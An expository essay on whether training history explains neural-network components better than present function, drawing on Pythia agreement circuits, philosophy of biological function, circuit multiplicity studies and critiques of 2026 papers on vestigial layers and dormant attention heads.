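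To find which head a neuron worked through, the researchers intervened on the neuron twice, the second time with one head's contribution held fixed. The part of the effect that disappeared had gone through that head. Early on, the most important neurons worked mainly through head 7 of layer 15, and by the end mainly through head 7 of layer 13. Many of the same neurons remained in the mechanism after this change. Those before layer 13 could stay useful because they write into the residual stream, which both heads read.

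In four of the ten 410M runs, the head that was strongest at step 2,000 was still the strongest at the end of training. In the other six, a different head had become the strongest, in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. The set of the three strongest heads changed in every run.

Head 7 of layer 15 may be a vestigial component, since it once accounted for about half the effect and now accounts for almost none. But the study tested it only on agreement, so it may have taken on another function, as some early induction heads seem to do.

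### Narrowing compared with cleanup

The narrowing bears only a limited resemblance to grokking, to which Yao and colleagues compare it. In the arithmetic networks, cleanup removed a circuit that had been lowering test accuracy. The Pythia models already did well on new sentences at step 2,000, and their accuracy slipped as the circuit narrowed. The later circuit also shares many of its neurons with the earlier one, which suggests that one mechanism became concentrated, not that a better one replaced it.

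A neuron can drop out of the $k_{50}$ set without losing its signal. The measure is relative, so it falls whenever the top neurons grow stronger, even if the others stay the same. Something like this happened in Pythia 1B, where the highest estimated contribution of any neuron at the subject position rose from 0.05 at step 2,000 to 0.40 at the end of training, while the total agreement gap grew only from 3.21 to 3.48.

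An experiment on the finished model suggests that the neurons outside the circuit retain very little of the signal. Yao and colleagues left the 18 circuit neurons untouched and replaced the activity of all the other MLP neurons in the relevant layers and positions with activity from different sentences. The gap was 3.68 when the subjects of those sentences had the same grammatical number as the original subject, and 3.54 when they had the opposite number. The number information outside the circuit therefore changed the gap by only 0.14. The test excludes the first layer and treats thousands of neurons as a group, so it doesn't show what became of the several hundred that had mattered at step 2,000. They may now contribute to other predictions.

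The study doesn't identify what drives the narrowing. Weight decay alone is probably too slow. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that received no gradient would lose about 15% of its size in the 16,000 steps in which most of the narrowing occurred. Gradients therefore probably caused most of the narrowing, by strengthening some neurons or repurposing others. Training the same seeds with and without weight decay would show how much weight decay contributes.

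Yao and colleagues hypothesize that the early circuit forms by chance from features that help, then serves as a scaffold for the sparser one. The overlap between the two circuits' neurons is consistent with the sparse circuit growing out of the early one. But part of the early circuit remained in the final one, so "reuse" describes those neurons better than "scaffold". No one has yet prevented the early, diffuse stage to test whether the sparse circuit forms without it.

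## Can training history explain a component better than its present function?

In Pythia, many of the neurons in the narrow circuit for subject-verb agreement came from a diffuse circuit that preceded it. Studying the narrow circuit alone can show how the finished model chooses "are" over "is", but explaining why the circuit uses those particular neurons requires the earlier checkpoints. Researchers who argue for studying training have taken much of their vocabulary from evolutionary biology, where philosophers have long disagreed over whether a part's function depends on its history or on what it does now.

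### The case for studying training

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who look only at a finished network can mistake a side effect of training for a crucial part. She uses "creationism" to mean interpreting a network without considering how it developed. She opens with the analogy of a bird that feeds a cuckoo chick in its own nest. Europeans once thought the bird was a generous host, and it is hard to see that the bird is being tricked without knowing the cuckoo's evolutionary history.

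She takes four possibilities from biology. A feature may be vestigial, like the tailbone. It may depend on something that came earlier, as a complex eye depends on light sensing. It may have lost out to a competitor, as eyesight can in an animal that relies on smell. Or it may be a side effect that influences nothing, which is how she describes junk DNA.

In a more concrete example from her own research, she and her coauthors trained text classifiers with different random seeds and found that the finished models fell into clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that each run had become trapped in one region of the loss landscape, but they could not tell from the final models whether one cluster was instead an early stage that slower runs had not yet left. Checkpoints showed that models near the center of a cluster became more strongly tied to it during training, although some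 others moved to the better cluster. Runs could therefore become trapped, and slowness alone did not explain the clusters.

In her 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way, and says that most interpretability research is about the how. She also suggests using timing as evidence, since a structure responsible for an ability should appear together with it during training, as syntactic attention and grammatical ability did in BERT.

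The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research program for studying why a model developed a behavior. It would measure progress by what the answers let researchers do: predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene when a run goes wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces a chosen property. The paper treats these abilities as signs of understanding rather than understanding itself, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict a result without explaining it.

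Biderman and colleagues also describe the simplest historical check, which is to compare a trained network with its random starting weights. Sparse autoencoders and saliency maps (pictures of which inputs influenced an output) both give plausible interpretations of untrained networks. Training can't have created a structure that such a method finds at step 0.

Saphra limits the claim in two ways. Observing training can't establish causes without interventions, and some questions, such as whether a certain neuron responds to a certain property of the input, can be answered without knowing the training history. The class-selective neurons she uses as her main example have not yet been shown to be remnants of earlier training.

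### What counts as a function

Whether a component has lost its function depends on what a function is. One tradition goes back to a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright, which tied a thing's function to the reason it is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits the article with reorienting the whole debate. Philosophers of biology developed versions of Wright's idea in which the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favored ancestors whose hearts pumped blood. Hearts also make sounds, but selection did not favor them for that, so making sounds is not one of their functions.

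Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that naming a part's function explains what the larger system does, not why the part exists. He imagines a stone fragment that falls from a ruined building and embeds itself in a mosaic. For centuries, the local people use its shadow to tell the time. Indicating the time is now the stone's function, but the stone is not there because it casts a shadow.

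In a network, Cummins's notion of function concerns what a component contributes to the output now, so it corresponds to the test of present use. Wright's concerns the effect that led training to build the component, so it corresponds roughly to earlier use. Griffiths's *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* connects the two by identifying a trait's proper functions with the roles, in Cummins's sense, that the trait played in making ancestors fit. The counterpart for a network is an ordinary functional analysis of an early checkpoint, with low loss in place of fitness.

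Vestiges are a problem for the historical notion of function. In a standard formula given by Buller, a trait has a function if selection favored it for the corresponding effect at some point in evolutionary history. Taken literally, the formula would mean the human appendix still has the function it had in distant ancestors. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, describe that function as housing bacteria that break down cellulose, which humans no longer need to digest. They call the appendix an adaptation that is no longer adaptive. Reading, by contrast, is highly useful but did not evolve for its use.

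In 1994, Godfrey-Smith proposed one repair, which is to require that selection *recently* favored the trait for that effect. The appendix then has no function, and a vestige is a trait that selection once favored for an effect but no longer does. Schwartz objects in *Proper Function and Recent Selection* that a trait may have persisted because there were no variants for selection to choose between, or because selection favored it for a different effect. He proposes asking instead whether the trait has continued to be useful.

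Biologists also have names for features that are neither maintained adaptations nor vestiges. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared some traits that selection may never have favored to spandrels, the tapering spaces that form wherever a dome rests on arches. In 1982 Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced "exaptation" for a feature whose present use is not the one selection shaped it for. Class selectivity would resemble a spandrel if ordinary training maintains it as a side effect. The second-layer heads that switched from in-context learning to the strategy that replaced it are closer to exaptations, though they kept matching and copying much as before.

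### Where the comparison with evolution holds and fails

Evolution and gradient descent both build on what already exists, and neither looks ahead, which is enough to make vestiges, by-products and reuse possible.

The rest of the analogy is weaker. Natural selection works on a population whose members differ and pass on their traits, whereas a training run changes a single network. Buller's formula refers to selection for a trait "over alternative items", but a run contains no alternative versions of a head to select from. Mutations are also undirected, while the gradient gives every weight a direction. Saphra grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution. Some philosophers extend the historical notion of function to processes other than natural selection, which would allow it to cover training, but they would still need to explain what takes the place of selection there.

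Researchers can train the same architecture from many random seeds to get a population of models. Saphra has compared such models to check whether a structure and a behavior go together across runs, which gives stronger evidence than a single model can. But no run inherits anything from another, so the models are a population only in the statistical sense.

For recent selection, a fairly exact counterpart exists in networks trained with weight decay. Under plain gradient descent with decay, a weight $w$ stops changing when the push from the loss balances the shrinkage:

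$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\lambda w$$

When a positive weight $w$ holds steady against weight decay, the gradient of the training loss with respect to $w$ is negative, so making the weight slightly smaller would raise the loss. A component that keeps its size under strong decay must therefore be lowering the training loss a little, much as a biological trait maintained by recent selection contributes to fitness.

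Both of Schwartz's problems apply here too. Under mild decay an idle weight barely shrinks, so its persistence is almost no evidence that it is used, just as a trait can persist because no variants compete with it. The balance shows only that the weight helps with something. A head might keep its size because of a new use after losing the use that explains its origin, and the same equation would hold.

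A network's history is much easier to study than an organism's. Amundson and Lauder (1994) note that biologists who study anatomical form consider it virtually impossible to identify past selection on a particular structure. A researcher with a network's checkpoints still has its earlier versions, can ablate parts of them, and can rerun training with one thing changed. This advantage mostly disappears for large commercial models. Saphra says that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, even when they give some access to a model's internals, and that access to more than one training run is rarer still.

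### The objection from the final weights

The most serious objection to explaining a component by its training history is that a network's output depends only on its input and its weights. If someone copied a trained network's final weights into an untrained one, the copy would behave identically on every input, although it had never been trained. Training history therefore can't be part of how the network works.

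The objection is correct, and Cummins's view of function agrees with it. In another of his examples, people use a bowl-like depression in a huge stone to hold holy water. Knowing that a glacier carved it doesn't help explain how it holds water. But he also says that explaining why a naturally occurring structure is there requires specifying what caused it to appear, and that we can't do this by citing its present function. For a component of a network, those causes lie in training. The objection doesn't affect this part of the case for history.

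The final weights determine the effect of pruning a network. Together with the new data and the optimizer's settings and stored averages, they also determine the result of further training. A researcher can therefore test either outcome directly without knowing the network's history. This weakens another claim by defenders of history, that it helps to predict these outcomes.

| Question about a component | Do the final weights settle it? | What training history adds |
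|---|---|---|
| What does it contribute to this output? | yes | nothing |
| What happens if someone removes it? | yes, by trying it | hints about which parts to remove, and which to remove together |
| What happens if training continues? | yes, given the data and the optimizer | hints about which lost abilities will return quickly |
| Why is it there? | no | the use that built it or kept it |
| Would another run build it? | no | evidence from reruns with the early phase changed |

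For pruning and retraining, then, training history is a shortcut. It can be valuable in a model with thousands of heads, where nobody can test every combination of them, but it can also mislead. In the two-layer image-label network, a second layer that had once supported in-context learning let the network relearn it quickly, but so did some second layers that had never supported it. Relearning speed depended on the state of the weights, which several histories could produce.

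Unlike the others, the last two questions in the table can't be answered by examining the final network. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar split in research on data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for a behavior. One method reshuffles the data and retrains. Another keeps the actual run fixed and estimates how much each example influenced that particular model. Because later examples have more influence, the two methods can give different answers, and Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse them. Like the first method, the question "Would this component exist without the early phase?" concerns runs that did not happen. So does almost every question a developer wants to answer before training the next model.

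The objection based on the final weights also doesn't apply to predictions made during training, when those weights don't exist yet. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which a model's intermediate checkpoints predicted what it would finally memorize better than smaller, fully trained models did.

### When present function is hard to read

The objection also assumes that the final weights make clear what each part does. The weights determine the network's behavior, but finding a part's function takes experiments, usually ablation.

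Ablating a part of a network can fail to reveal its function if the part has a backup. Cummins's kidneys illustrate the problem. The function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, but his right kidney could do this alone. If a part had to be necessary in order to have a function, scientists who knew only of the left kidney would have been wrong about what it does. Ablation can also suggest a function that a part doesn't have. Saphra points out in the Quanta Magazine interview that switching off a neuron may destroy an ability only because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model. In The Gradient, she adds that interventions put a network into conditions it may not be robust to, whether or not the part belongs to its main strategy.

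The typical evidence that a component is vestigial is an ablation effect that was large early in training and is small at the end. A component that has stopped working produces that pattern, but so does one that still works and has acquired a backup. Checkpoints alone don't distinguish the two cases, but a researcher can ablate the component together with the mechanism that seems to have replaced it. If the component matters once its successor is gone, it still works and is redundant. If it still makes no difference, the case for calling it vestigial is much stronger. No one has run this test on the agreement head in Pythia 1B whose effect fell from about half to almost nothing.

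Redundancy can go so far that several different circuits explain the same behavior equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this in networks small enough to try every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Researchers searched a network for circuits that compute XOR. For every subset of the network that connects inputs to output, they deleted everything else and checked whether the subset still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so without error. They then tried to read the neurons of each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit that were consistent with its activity.

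The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two known algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so by the field's usual criteria the network was running both.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five, although networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer. In the last few layers of a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits. All of these networks are much smaller than a language model, and the researchers accept that the problem might shrink with scale, but they say someone would have to show why. They also consider whether having many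 explanations matters, since one that predicts behavior and allows control may be good enough.

A neuron may belong to one perfect circuit and be absent from another, so whether it is judged vestigial or given a present function can depend on which circuit the researcher happened to find. Each of the 85 circuits is sufficient by itself, so a test of sufficiency can't show which of them the intact network relies on.

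Checkpoints might narrow the choice between candidate circuits. If one circuit already computed XOR when the network's accuracy first rose and another began to do so much later, the older one better explains how the ability arose, but the finished network may not rely on it. Méloux and colleagues varied how long networks trained and concluded that training dynamics may reduce the number of explanations without removing the problem, though they did not compare candidates over time.

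### An aid that some networks can lose

A preprint from September 2026, *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, shows how much can depend on the path of training when architecture, data and training budget are the same. The researchers gave each attention head an extra term in its score for how well position $i$ matches position $j$:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + g\,B_{ij}$$

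Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, $B_{ij}$ is a learned bias that depends on the distance between the two positions, and $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1. A second bias, based on content, made almost no difference. The main task was associative recall, in which the network sees key-value pairs and must give the value that goes with a queried key. The networks had two layers and about 35,000 parameters, and most runs lasted 3,600 steps.

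The network reached 77.2% accuracy when it could set the gate itself. The researchers then tested the networks with the gate at zero, after various schedules.

| How training handled the position bias | Accuracy with the bias off |
|---|---|
| network sets the gate freely | 9.5% |
| off throughout | 9.1% |
| on until step 600, then faded to zero by step 1,050 | 73.4% |
| faded evenly over the whole run | 61.7% |
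| switched off at step 600 | 9.7% |
| switched off at step 1,050 | 29.3% |
| faded in two jumps | 21.2% |
| set freely, then 2,550 more steps with the bias off | 17.8% |

Only gradual removal produced a network that could work without the bias, so the bias is a scaffold in the strict sense. The last row matters most for the question of history because those networks trained without the bias for as long as the successful ones did. The amount of training without it therefore can't explain the difference.

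The researchers explain the need for a gradual fade by picturing the best weights $\theta^*$ as a point that moves when the gate changes. In one step the point moves by about

$$\Delta \approx |g_{t+1}-g_t|\;\lVert H^{-1}A\rVert$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves around the point and $A$ how strongly a change in the gate tilts it. If the move is small, gradient descent can follow. If it is too large, the network finds itself outside the region from which descent leads back to the solution. The account fits the results, but the experiments vary only the schedule and do not measure $H$ or $A$.

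The researchers also traced three networks, examining them every 300 steps, and concluded that the circuit that works without the bias consolidates only after the gate has reached zero. The evidence is a little weaker than this conclusion. Attention to the right value first passed their threshold at step 1,500, well after the fade, but the heads were first found to be important at step 1,200. They could have become important at any time after step 900, when the fade was still under way. The evenly faded networks also reached 61.7% although their gate got to zero only at the end of the run, which suggests that much of the new circuit can form while the bias is still shrinking.

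The pattern held in networks with about 265,000 parameters and on a task of continuing repeated tokens. It did not hold for in-context linear regression, where networks trained without the bias had a loss of 0.072, close to the 0.065 after a fade.

In this experiment, setting the gate to zero in a finished network is enough to show whether it needs the bias, without knowing the schedule used in training. But the schedule explains why two networks with the same design, similar accuracy and the same training data respond so differently to that test.

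### Two loose uses of the label

Researchers have also called components "vestigial" on much thinner evidence than in the cases above. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) applies the word to layers 14 and 17 of SmolLM2-135M, a 30-layer language model. Wietrzykowski calls them "anti-layers" because they seem to make the model worse, and compares them to the human appendix.

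Wietrzykowski tested each layer by replacing its weights with the average of the two neighboring layers' weights and measuring perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) on ten English sentences. The intact model's perplexity was 22.60. Replacing layer 11 raised it by a factor of more than 600, replacing layer 14 raised it by 5.0%, and replacing layer 17 lowered it by 0.6%. The last two changes are too small to be more than weak evidence of harm when measured on ten sentences.

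A second test looks stronger only if the intact model's perplexity was 22.60, and other figures in the study suggest it was lower. Wietrzykowski added random noise to one layer's weights and then retrained only that layer. Perplexity was 19.4 with noise in layer 14 and 18.5 with noise in layer 17. With noise in layer 5 it was 21.2, already below 22.60, yet the model took ten steps of retraining to come within 1.1 times the baseline. Most of the percentages that the study gives for other changes to the weights imply a baseline of about 18.1, which also fits the recovery times. Compared with 18.1, noise in either layer 14 or layer 17 made the model slightly worse. After retraining, the model was about level with the intact one for layer 14 and better by half a point for layer 17, which retraining alone could explain.

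The harm is therefore doubtful, and the study contains no evidence that the layers were useful earlier in training. Wietrzykowski suggests that they were "potentially once functional", but examined only the finished model and lists the lack of data from training as a limitation. Calling the two layers vestigial would require at least ablating them at early checkpoints.

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) gives better evidence that certain components are idle. It studies BLOOM, a family of language models whose heads use ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. In four BLOOM models, between 31% and 44% of the heads give most of their attention to the first token, regardless of the input. Schallon calls these heads dormant, a more careful word than redundant, on the grounds that they can be revived.

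To revive the collapsed heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Schallon gave their query, key and value matrices new random weights, set their output matrices to zero so that the heads would not disturb the rest of the model at first, and trained only these heads. The number of heads with ordinary attention patterns rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Training the collapsed heads for 15 epochs without resetting them revived none.

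The benefit to the model is less clear than the change in attention. Perplexity on the training text fell from 16.99 to 15.10, but on twelve other prompts it rose from 21.45 to 28.76. In a version whose heads trained on general web text, perplexity on unseen web text fell from 32.42 to 29.30. That gain came through the reset heads, because only they could change, but they may only have adapted to one kind of text.

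Schallon attributes the collapse to ALiBi's distance penalties, which differ between heads, and says that it affects the heads with the steepest penalties. The study's table of penalties shows the reverse. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the collapsed heads are mostly those numbered 9 to 15, and head 15 has the mildest penalty, about 1/180 of head 0's. A simpler explanation is that a head with a steep penalty can't attend to the first token from far away, so only heads with mild penalties can collapse onto it. The collapse would then be a product of the architecture and of training in general, not a trace of an earlier mechanism.

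The revival also does not suggest that the heads kept an old ability. A head that retained part of a former mechanism might relearn it quickly from its existing weights, but these heads came back only after a reset had erased their weights, leaving only a place in the network where a head could form. Schallon writes that revival adds capacity that the model "never had access to", which would mean that the heads had no earlier use to lose, but this too is an inference from the finished model. The attention sinks in Pythia 1B look much like the collapsed BLOOM heads, but they are better candidates for vestiges because Xu did show an earlier use for them.
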